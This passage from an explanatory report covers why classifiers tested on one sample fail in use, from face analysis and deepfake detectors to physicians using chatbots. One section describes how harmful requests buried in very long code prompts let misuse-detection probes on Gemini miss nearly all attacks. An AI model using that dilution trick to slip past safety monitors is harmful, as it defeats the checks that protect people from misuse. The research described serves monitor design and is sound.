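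These averages don't show how often convenience samples do harm, because the team discarded every sample that reduced the score by less than 0.1. Suppose 90 of 100 biased samples lower the score by 0.02 each and the other ten lower it by 0.25 each. The average loss is 0.043, but it rises to 0.25 once the 90 are discarded. An algorithm also chose the cases to distort a relationship, whereas a hospital studies the patients it happens to have. INCONVENIENT shows how badly standard methods can fail on a biased sample, and gives developers a difficult test for new methods.

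When the researchers made the algorithm start with a larger share of the available cases, the loss shrank for every method. The larger samples had to include cases that the algorithm would otherwise have left out, so they resembled the full population more closely.

To test whether a language model could notice the distortions, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the effects estimated from 300 biased samples and asked which looked suspicious. On average, the five features it found most suspicious included about two of the five that had changed most (37.4%), compared with 16.8% for random choice. It did best when the sample exaggerated an effect (42.7%) and worst when the sample weakened one (32.7%), perhaps because an implausibly strong effect is easier to notice than a weakened one.

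The model did better than chance but missed most of the changed features. The researchers didn't ask it to correct the estimates or make predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have recovered any of the lost accuracy. Because the datasets are public, the model's training data may have included some of them, or discussions of them. A company's private records would be a harder test, particularly if they include features that people rarely write about.

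## Gaps measured in classifiers put to use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose what to change. In real use, several conditions usually change at once, and often nobody records the correct answers. Measuring a gap requires accuracy figures from the test and from use on the same scale, and some idea of what else changed. Few published cases include all of this, and some of the best measurements come from data that researchers assembled to imitate use.

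### The people in the data

A program that analyses faces may be used on people of any skin colour, but older test sets contained few people with darker skin. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sorted the people in two of these sets by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin types. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru also studied commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and found that accuracy differed between groups defined by both gender and skin type.

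An invented example shows how such a test set can hide a difference. Suppose a program is wrong about 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned ones. With the proportions in Adience, its test error is

0.862 × 1% + 0.138 × 20% = 3.6%

In a town where half the people have darker skin, the error is 10.5%. This problem is milder than the parcel company's because the test set includes some of the people it underrepresents, so the developers could measure each group separately or reweight the result. But a sample of 1,000 faces with the test set's proportions includes only 138 people with darker skin. If half of them are women, a measured accuracy of 80% for darker-skinned women is based on 69 pictures and is uncertain by about nine points either way.

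Official measurements in the United States mostly concern a different task, face recognition, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms it tested matched photographs more accurately for some demographic groups than for others. The differences depended on the algorithm, the application and the data.

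NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with a summary table last updated in March 2025, separates two kinds of face recognition error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, so a gap between groups may come partly from cameras and lighting as well as from who was in the training data. A test set of well-lit portraits leaves out poor-quality photographs, no matter what mix of people it includes.

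Results for a third task, estimating a person's age, are more encouraging. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press report on one update of NIST's tests, average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. Those figures come from tests of programs that companies submitted, so they don't show how well a shop or a police force will use them.

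The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores to look for people it suspected of repeated shoplifting. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, reports that the regulators noted higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Stores can also differ in their cameras and lighting, so comparing their false-positive rates can't show how much of the difference came from the customers' faces.

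As of March 2026, the same organisation had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face match. This count can't be converted into an error rate without the number of searches that police made. It also reflects human mistakes. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

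Speech recognition has a similar problem with accents. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites tests by Awasthi and colleagues in which leading systems had a word error rate of 4% for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian English. Piratla attributes the difference to training data biased towards certain accents. The error rates for Indian English span 44 percentage points, so a single average would hide most of the variation.

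### Fakes from a later year

Deepfakes are pictures, recordings or videos generated or altered with AI. The tools for making them change quickly, but a detector's training data stops at a particular date. The data therefore leaves out fakes made with newer tools, however varied it is in other ways.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists and fact-checkers, and from posts on X that other users had marked as possibly manipulated. It covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

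The team ran nine open-source detectors on the new collection, three for each medium, and compared the results with each detector's performance on the test data from its original paper. They then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. They also tested 22 commercial detectors. The table gives AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The first three columns of figures are averages of three detectors.

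| Medium | Original test data | Material from 2024 | Material from 2024, after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The open-source detectors did little better than guessing. The video detectors' reported scores fell by about 41%, although the paper's summary gives 50%. Either percentage understates the loss, because their lead over guessing fell from 0.43 to 0.05.

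Labelling errors can't explain results this poor. Seven people checked the material by looking for original sources and signs of manipulation, and left out anything they could not settle. The team's leader reviewed a tenth of the labels and disagreed with between 6.6% and 9% of them, depending on the medium. Most of these disagreements were about whether a case was too uncertain to label, and at most 2.1% were between "real" and "fake".

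The labels make the commercial audio detectors look better than they are. When the sources didn't settle whether a recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The last column also slightly overstates performance because it shows the best of several detectors, chosen by their results on this material.

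A more serious alternative explanation is that the examples were harder. People often sent material to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether it was real, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than the older test sets. The cleaning described earlier has the opposite effect, because collectors drop the doubtful examples. A journalist who checks suspicious clips will see similarly hard cases, but a social network that scans every upload would also see many obvious ones, so the same detector could do better there.

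Chandra and colleagues looked for features associated with the detectors' mistakes. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on others. Retraining the detectors on a collection that included such videos reduced the difference to 5.4%, which is good evidence that the lack of these videos in the earlier training data had caused much of the gap.

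Some videos contained fake objects or places instead of fake faces. The detectors were 17.4% less accurate on these before retraining and 35.5% less accurate afterwards. The gap probably grew because retraining improved accuracy mainly on other videos. Chandra and colleagues suggest that most video detectors are built on the assumption that any manipulation will be in the face. If they are right, more training examples will be of limited use until developers also change which parts of a video the detectors analyze.

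The retrained audio detectors were 7.2% less accurate on languages other than English and 17.9% less accurate on recordings with background music. Forgers often add music, so an attacker can easily produce this condition.

The retrained detectors' scores come from a held-out part of the same collection. They show that detectors can learn from 2024 material, but not how well those detectors would identify fakes made by later tools. The commercial results are for versions available in December 2024, so they don't describe current products either.

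All of these scores also omit some files. Some detectors couldn't process a video that was too long or that showed a face in too few frames, and the team excluded such files from that detector's results. People using a detector would still need an answer for those files. A detector that was right about 90% of the files it could process, but couldn't process one in five, would give a correct answer for only 72% of all files. The parcel company would have the same problem if its conveyor camera often produced blurred pictures that the classifier rejected, because staff would have to inspect those boxes by hand.

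### Prompts a hundred times longer

Companies that run language models also need classifiers to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. One method that needs little compute is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on Google's language model and found that prompt length could make them useless.

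The team at Google DeepMind trained most of its probes on short prompts, because training on long ones costs far more. Computer security experts had labelled the short attack prompts, which contained fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The team made long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by combining short requests with large amounts of public computer code. It made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

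The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed and how often it raised a false alarm on harmless coding prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
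| Probe that adds up 20 maximum scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt itself | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The first probe gives every token a score and averages the scores:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +2 and each token of ordinary code scores −0.1. On its own, the request averages +2. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average falls to almost −0.1, which is the average for code alone. The probe still scores every token correctly, but the average no longer reveals the harmful request.

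An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but it can fail the same way. Even if each of the 50 harmful tokens had 1,000 times the weight of a code token, together they would have only about 5% of the total weight.

Taking the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, independently of the others. The chance that a prompt contains at least one is then

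1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 1% for a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. The probe with 20 maximum scores shows this pattern, since it missed none of the long attacks but raised an alarm on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The last probe in the table takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It did well on long prompts although the team had trained it only on short ones. A classifier can therefore work under a condition missing from its training data if its design suits that condition. But the team found out which designs worked by testing them on long prompts, and a test on short prompts alone would have given little reason to choose this probe. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took about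 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

The long attacks differ from the short ones in their harmful requests as well as their length, but those requests don't seem to have been harder to recognise. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed slightly fewer of the long attacks than of the short ones, and so did the attention probe after training on long prompts. These two classifiers therefore did no worse under the same change that made others fail. The long prompts were artificial, and real attackers may hide requests in other ways, so the miss rates are not estimates for Gemini's actual traffic.

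### Test prompts and real conversations

Developers also use collections of harmful requests to test whether a language model refuses them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations.

Kaur measured similarity in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, represents each prompt by the words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The second uses a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so prompts with similar meanings can score as similar even if they share few words.

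| Method | Similarity among the test prompts | Similarity between test prompts and real queries |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Neural network | 0.19 | 0.055 |

By either method, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Measures of the distance between whole collections also separated the test prompts from the real queries, but the two sets of test prompts were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Agreement between results on the two sets therefore doesn't show that either represents real use.

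Some of this difference is inevitable. Five hundred recipes would also resemble one another more than they resemble general conversation, because people talk about many other things. AdvBench and HarmBench are also meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. Kaur stresses that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks, and they may be quite close. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

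A developer can still draw a limited conclusion from a good result. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, and the prompts are independent, the upper 95% limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. As with the parcels at night, that limit doesn't apply to kinds of prompt that the collection leaves out, only to prompts drawn the same way. Many test prompts also come from shared templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect would make the 520 prompts only as informative as about 274 independent ones.

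### When people use the model

A test prompt usually states the whole problem, but people using a language model may leave out a detail, ask a vague question or ignore a good answer. Studies of this compare the model alone with people using it. They test a person and a model together rather than a classifier, but they are relevant here because testing the model alone omits the user.

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgements from MMLU, a standard test for language models. They gave the questions to two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. For the main study, they recruited 650 people, who answered some questions alone and others after chatting with one of the models. Participants could ask the model whatever they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

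When tested without users, GPT-4o was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. The difference was nine points when people went straight to the chatbot, and five when they first tried to answer the question themselves. A company choosing between the models by their test scores would therefore greatly overestimate how much more its users would benefit from GPT-4o.

About half of the mismatch came from the format of the test. Many published tests ask a model to reply with only the letter of an answer. Scores from that method differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points. When Chang and colleagues let the model write a full reply and extracted its answer afterwards, still without a user, the average difference fell to ten points.

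The remaining difference varied between questions and models. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. The researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if users had made no difference. Users sometimes lowered accuracy by leaving out part of the question, and sometimes raised it by noticing a mistake. In mathematics, GPT-4o made few mistakes for users to notice, so they did worse than the model alone. Llama-3.1-8b made more, and its accuracy didn't drop when people used it.

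A medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found a larger loss. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, and both groups could use their normal reference sources. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Examiners who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

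The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the model, so they had not simply ignored it. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Its estimated lead over the physicians without it was 16 points, with a 95% interval from two to 30. But GPT-4 alone was tested in only three runs on the six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

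Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have helped the physicians. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first impression and that they dismissed correct suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The prompt is the most obvious difference between the two conditions, but the trial can't show how much of the gap it caused.

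Accuracy doesn't always fall when people use a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave three written cases to 68 students. Those who could use ChatGPT-4o chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The model's first suggestion was correct 71.6% of the time.

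This trial removed much of the variation in how people ask. The students using ChatGPT-4o had to enter the complete case with a prompt the researchers supplied, and to try again if they left something out. They could then ask follow-up questions, and half of them did. The result suggests that a model's performance can carry over to users if they give it the same information as in the test. The two medical trials also differed in their participants, cases, models and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

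The students' lead over the model was small, and it came from a single case. The 34 students in the ChatGPT-4o group gave 102 answers. The published percentages work out to 73 correct first suggestions from the model and 79 correct answers from the students. Across two of the three cases, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. In the third, about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, the model was right six times out of 34 and the students 18 times.

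Before consulting ChatGPT-4o, 25 of the 34 students had diagnosed the patient correctly. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis instead, and 13 of them gave that as their final answer. Two others who had started with the right diagnosis asked the model about the age limit for that disease and kept their original answer.

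## Finding a missing condition before and after deployment

The parcel company can look for the missing condition before its night staff complain. The least demanding method needs only a written description of how the system will be used, and the most demanding needs correct labels for live cases.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the conditions of use | People who know the work | Conditions to compare with the collection | Conditions nobody thinks of |
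| Hold out whole sources | Labelled data from several sources | Accuracy on a new source | Conditions that every source lacks |
| Vary conditions on purpose | A list, and control over the conditions | The effect of each condition | Conditions missing from the list |
| Measure accuracy by slice | A labelled test set | Accuracy under each condition | Conditions absent from the test set |
| Compare unlabelled inputs | Inputs from use | A warning that the inputs differ | Changes in which answer is correct |
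| Label a random sample from use | Inputs from use and their correct labels | Accuracy in use | Most rare conditions |

### Describing the intended use

Groh suggests that developers first establish whom the task is designed for, when and where it takes place, why people do it, how they measure the result, and whether anyone is doing something that could alter the inputs or the labels. He argues that if the answers are unclear, it is also unclear what the model should generalise to. At the depot, the staff rota shows when the task takes place. Comparing the rota with the times stored in the photograph files would take an hour and reveal the missing night shift before any training.

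Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, propose that every dataset should come with a standard document, like the datasheet that accompanies an electronic component. Several of their questions concern selection:

- Is the dataset a sample from a larger set? If so, what is that set, does the sample represent it, and how did the creators check?
- What was the sampling strategy, including any sampling probabilities?
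- When did the creators collect the data, and with what equipment or procedure?
- What did they remove or change in cleaning, and did they keep the raw data?
- For which tasks should people not use the dataset?

"Datasheets for Datasets" advises creators to read all its questions before collecting data, while they can still change the plan. An employee who has to describe the larger set as "all parcels handled at this depot" and the sample as "those handled between nine and five" may notice that the sample leaves out parcels handled at other hours. Recording the sampling probabilities would also preserve the numbers developers need for reweighting.

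Few public datasets come with this information. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) covers 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites. Of their download pages, 53% explained how the creators had acquired the data, 39% described the sampling, cleaning or labelling, 19% gave the period of collection, and 2% named uses to avoid. The study looked only at the download pages, so an accompanying paper may have said more. Some kinds of information appeared on every page of one website and on none of another's, depending on whether the site's standard form had a field for them. Lighting goes unrecorded at the depot for the same reason, because the labelling form has no column for it.

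A datasheet contains only what its writers noticed and chose to include. Gebru and colleagues accept that creators can't anticipate every use, and that many unwanted biases are hard to identify without labels the creators may not have, such as people's age or ethnicity.

In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of systems it classes as high-risk to consider the setting of use. This category includes some biometric systems but probably not a program that looks for dented boxes. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also take into account, as far as that purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance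 and work out how to address them. They can meet the requirements by combining datasets, so a separate night collection could fill a gap in a daylight one.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. One stated reason is that the technical standards were late. If a developer lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly.

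Article 10 doesn't specify how to show that data represent a setting, or how large a gap is acceptable. *Recital 122*, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that regulators should presume compliance with the relevant data-governance measure if a developer has trained and tested the system on data reflecting the setting of use. The developer still has to show that the data reflect that setting.

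### Holding out whole sources

A company with labelled data from several places can train on some of them and test on the others. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets for tests of this kind in *WILDS* (2020), with recorded sources or groups such as hospitals, cameras, countries and reviewers. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Devil's in the Data* (2022), they considered how people might use the models and then looked for data that varied more in things like time of day, camera and location.

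Miller and colleagues later used two of the datasets, Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, to compare scores in old and new conditions. On the tissue patches in Camelyon17, a standard network detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy at the hospitals that had supplied its training data and 70.3% at a new hospital. For the wildlife photographs, Koh and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each species so that rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its animals that the network finds with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones, out of a possible 100.

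A gap of this kind can exaggerate the effect of the new conditions, because the new cases may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers in some regions plant more densely, making separate heads harder to detect even for a network trained there. To control for this, the team replaced part of the training data with pictures from the test regions and kept the test regions the same. Detection accuracy was 63.3% with this mixed training and 49.6% without it. Difficulty can't explain that difference, since both networks were tested on pictures from the same regions. The tumour comparison has no such control, so some of its 23-point gap could come from harder patches.

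Koh and colleagues chose datasets where a real change in conditions caused a large drop in performance, and left out others where it did little harm. Their results therefore show that large drops can happen, but not how often they do.

Finding a gap also doesn't show how to fix it. The team tried three training methods designed to use the recorded sources. They scored between 59.5% and 68.4% on tumours at the new hospital, all lower than ordinary training scored. A later version, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark* (2021), added unlabelled data for training methods to use. It also warns that methods that succeed on one type of shift may not succeed on others.

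Suppose the parcel company now has daylight photographs from six depots. It holds out each depot in turn, trains on the other five, and gets accuracies of 95%, 93%, 96%, 88%, 94% and 92%. The average is 93% and the standard deviation is 2.8 points. If depots are like independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a seventh is

93% ± 2.57 × 2.8 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 93% ± 8 points

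The factor 2.57 is larger than the usual 1.96 because six depots give only a rough idea of how much depots differ. The upper end is above 100%, which shows how rough the calculation is. Still, 85% to 100% is a more realistic forecast for a new depot than the ±0.3 points from a random split at one depot, though it applies only to daylight.

### Varying conditions on purpose

Developers who know which conditions matter can create them in experiments. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, recommend designing such experiments from the start of a project. They stress that this requires knowledge of the subject and illustrate it with falling objects. Someone drops a small metal ball on the Earth and on the Moon, measures its position every millisecond, and states a rule of free fall for each. The measurements may be perfect,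 but dropping a feather would show that the rule for the Earth ignores air resistance. The experimenter would think to try a feather only if they suspected that the kind of object matters.

In one of their exercises, the reader assesses a manufacturer's claim that a self-driving car trained on traffic in Tokyo can drive in large European cities because the cities are similar. Before designing a trial, a tester has to decide which differences between the cities could matter.

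The parcel company could photograph the same 100 boxes by day and at night. If the classifier is right about 97 of them by day and 60 at night, differences between the boxes can't explain the drop. ObjectNet applied the same idea to rooms, camera angles and object positions, though it doesn't include a photo of each object in every combination.

Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and wet or dry, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But if the company only wants every pair of settings from different conditions to occur together at least once, six well-chosen combinations are enough. Testing these six would include black wrapping at night and could reveal a failure there. It might miss a failure that needs black wrapping, darkness and rain together, and it would often leave several possible causes for the failures it found.

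To get the accuracy in use from a designed experiment, the company has to find out how often each condition occurs and weight the results accordingly. With equal numbers of day and night pictures, the unweighted average would be (97% + 60%) / 2 = 78.5%. Weighting the day result by 70% and the night result by 30% gives the 85.9% the company will see in practice.

### Measuring accuracy by slice

A slice is a subset of cases that share a condition, such as all pictures from one camera. If the test set records the condition, measuring accuracy on each slice needs no new data. One dataset that Koh and colleagues assembled contains online comments for a classifier to label as toxic or not. The classifier's average accuracy was 92.2%. When the team separated the comments by the group of people they mentioned, such as women or Muslims, and by the correct label, accuracy on the worst slice was 56.0%.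 Knowing the slices let the team use a training method that concentrates on the worst one, which raised that figure to 70.0%.

The worst of many slices will look bad partly by chance, as the ObjectNet backgrounds did. In another of the datasets, a classifier that predicted star ratings from product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but its accuracy was 53.8% or less for a tenth of reviewers. If each reviewer had 75 test reviews and the classifier were equally good for all of them, its accuracy would still be below about 65% for a tenth of reviewers. Chance would then account for roughly a third of the gap between 71.9% and 53.8%.

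Checking some conditions requires sensitive personal data. For example, a developer can't measure accuracy by ethnic origin without knowing people's ethnic origin, and European law restricts the use of such data. The amended AI Act allows an exception for detecting and correcting bias if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The developer must protect the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

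Automatic slice discovery is meant to find conditions that nobody recorded. A program turns each labelled test picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then searches for groups of similar pictures with unusually many errors. A person then looks through each group and tries to name what its pictures have in common. In 2022, Groh considered methods of this general kind promising, particularly those that use a network trained on both images and text to look for patterns in a model's failures. He was more doubtful about explanations of a model's individual answers, which he said often fail to reveal unknown shortcuts. The search by Salaudeen and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a program can find large groups on which better-scoring classifiers do worse.

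Such a search also produces false findings. Suppose a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 pictures, and the classifier's true error rate is 3% in every group. The chance that a group contains at least five errors is about 1.7%, so the program will report about 17 groups with error rates of 10% or more, even though the classifier is no worse on them. The company should therefore test each suspicious group on 50 new pictures of the same kind. Only about one false finding in 60 would reach 10% again.

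No slice can include pictures that the test set lacks, but the search might still provide a hint about what is missing. If a few of the depot's photographs were taken on late December afternoons, the program could group them and find more errors among them, which might lead somebody to think of the night shift.

### Comparing inputs without labels

Once the conveyor cameras are running, the company has plenty of pictures from real use, even if nobody has labelled them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested ways of using such pictures to detect a shift. The method that worked best overall has three steps.

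First, the existing classifier turns each picture into a few numbers, its estimated probability for each class. Next, for each class, a statistical test compares those probabilities in the old test set with those in the new pictures. It uses the largest gap between two curves,

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of pictures with a probability of z or less. Finally, the program reports a shift if the result for any class is too unlikely to be chance. With K classes, it requires a p-value below 0.05/K instead of 0.05, because more comparisons give more opportunities for a false alarm.

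Rabanser and colleagues simulated many kinds of shift in MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation and the removal of a class. The table gives the share of these shifts that the method detected.

| New pictures available | 10% of pictures affected | 50% affected | All affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

The team also trained a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, much as Torralba and Efros did with whole datasets. If this classifier does better than guessing on pictures it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ. The method needed more pictures to work well, but people can also get an idea of what has changed by looking at the pictures it most confidently labels as new.

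Suppose the parcel company's second classifier recognises every night picture but can't tell new daylight pictures from old ones. It labels night pictures "new" and all others "old". With equal numbers from each set, it is right about all the old pictures and 30% of the new ones, or 65% overall. On 200 pictures, chance alone would rarely produce more than 57%, so the difference would be clear within a day, and the pictures at the top of the list would all be dark.

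A rare condition is much harder to detect this way. If it affects 1% of the new pictures, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of 50.5%. The company would need about 62,000 pictures to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detecting individual unusual inputs may work better when few inputs are affected.

#### Why a detected difference may be harmless

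With enough pictures, a test of this kind will detect almost any difference, including ones that don't matter. Divide the cases into conditions, and let p_k be the share of condition k in use, q_k its share in the test set, and e_k the classifier's error rate under it. If each e_k is the same in both settings, then

error in use − error in the test = Σ (p_k − q_k) × e_k

The differences p_k − q_k add up to zero, so if the classifier is equally accurate under every condition, the whole sum is zero however much the proportions have changed. For example, a new label printer at the depot would change every picture, and a detector would flag the change at once, but accuracy would stay the same unless the classifier relied on the printed labels.

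Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real datasets. They trained a classifier on COIL-100 pictures of objects rotated by up to 175 degrees and tested it on the same objects rotated by 180 to 355 degrees. The detector found a shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop. The detector also found a shift between the standard MNIST training and test sets, because some of the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set. This shift was harmless too, but it suggests that even this carefully mixed split isn't quite i.i.d.

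Tests can also miss a harmful change. Comparing inputs can't reveal a concept shift, such as a decision to count torn stickers as damage. Some tests compare only the classifier's final answers. Suppose 20 of 100 night parcels are damaged, and the classifier misses all 20 but flags 20 intact ones. Its accuracy is 60%, but a test on the share of flagged parcels would find nothing wrong, because that share matches the share that are damaged.

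Rabanser and colleagues propose judging whether a shift is harmful by labelling the pictures that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the original classifier on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures. But the method selects the most unusual pictures. At the depot, these would all come from the night shift, so the company would measure an accuracy of about 60% and might mistake it for the accuracy over the whole day.

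Live pictures also arrive in runs that share the same lamp, weather and lorry. The standard tests assume that examples are independent, so they can raise an alarm over an ordinary change from one hour to the next. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for future work.

### Labelling a random sample of live cases

Biderman and Scheirer argue that the only way to evaluate an algorithm's real-world performance is to test it on freshly collected data from the population it will be used on. The company can do this before it relies on the classifier. For a few weeks, the program runs on the conveyor and stores its answers while staff continue to sort the parcels by hand. An inspector physically examines a random sample of all parcels that pass, without seeing the program's answers.

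Withholding the program's answers from staff prevents harm and also makes the check of its accuracy more reliable. An inspector who knows that the program has flagged a box may look harder for a dent. If staff act on the answers, they may check only the flagged parcels, which would reveal false alarms but no missed damage. In medicine, treatment after a correct alarm may also prevent the illness and make the alarm look false.

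Such a trial matters even for a widely used product. According to Stanford Magazine, the software company Epic trained a model to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 405,000 patient encounters at three healthcare organisations. The magazine reports that hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases. A hospital could have stored the model's alerts and compared them with later diagnoses before any doctor depended on them.

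Suppose the parcel company already suspects the night shift and labels 200 random night photographs. The classifier is right about 120 of them. The 95% interval is

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 60% ± 7 points

Weighting this and the daylight result by 30% and 70% again gives 85.9%. The uncertainties combine as

√((0.7 × 0.3)² + (0.3 × 6.8)²) ≈ 2 points

so the result is about 86% ± 2, if the assumed share of night parcels is right and the daylight result still holds. With another 10,000 daylight photographs instead, overall accuracy could still be anywhere from about 68% to 98%.

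Suspecting night pictures in advance saves the company a lot of labeling. If it drew its 200 photographs from the whole day, the interval would be ±5 points, and narrowing it to ±2 would take about 1,100 labels. However, the larger sample would include night pictures even if nobody had thought of them. The company can also combine the two approaches by sampling night parcels more heavily and weighting the results to account for the known chances of selection.

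Accuracy may change after the trial, so the company should keep sampling. Suppose it labels 100 random parcels a week and accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. One week's result is uncertain by about eight points either way, too much to show the fall. After four weeks, the combined result is uncertain by about four points, and that range will usually exclude 86%. Ackerman and colleagues describe tracking the share of calls that a customer-service chatbot passes to a person, which doesn't require labeling conversations. If the expected share is 5% and the actual share rises well above 10%, something has changed. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

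### When nobody can list every condition

Many of these methods depend on someone thinking of the right condition, and no list can be complete. Groh calls the kind of list he recommends "first-order, non-exhaustive". The depot's staff might remember night, rain and black wrapping but forget the reflective tape that one customer started using in March.

Random sampling from use avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list. If a condition affects a share p of cases, the chance that it appears at least once among n independent random cases is

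1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

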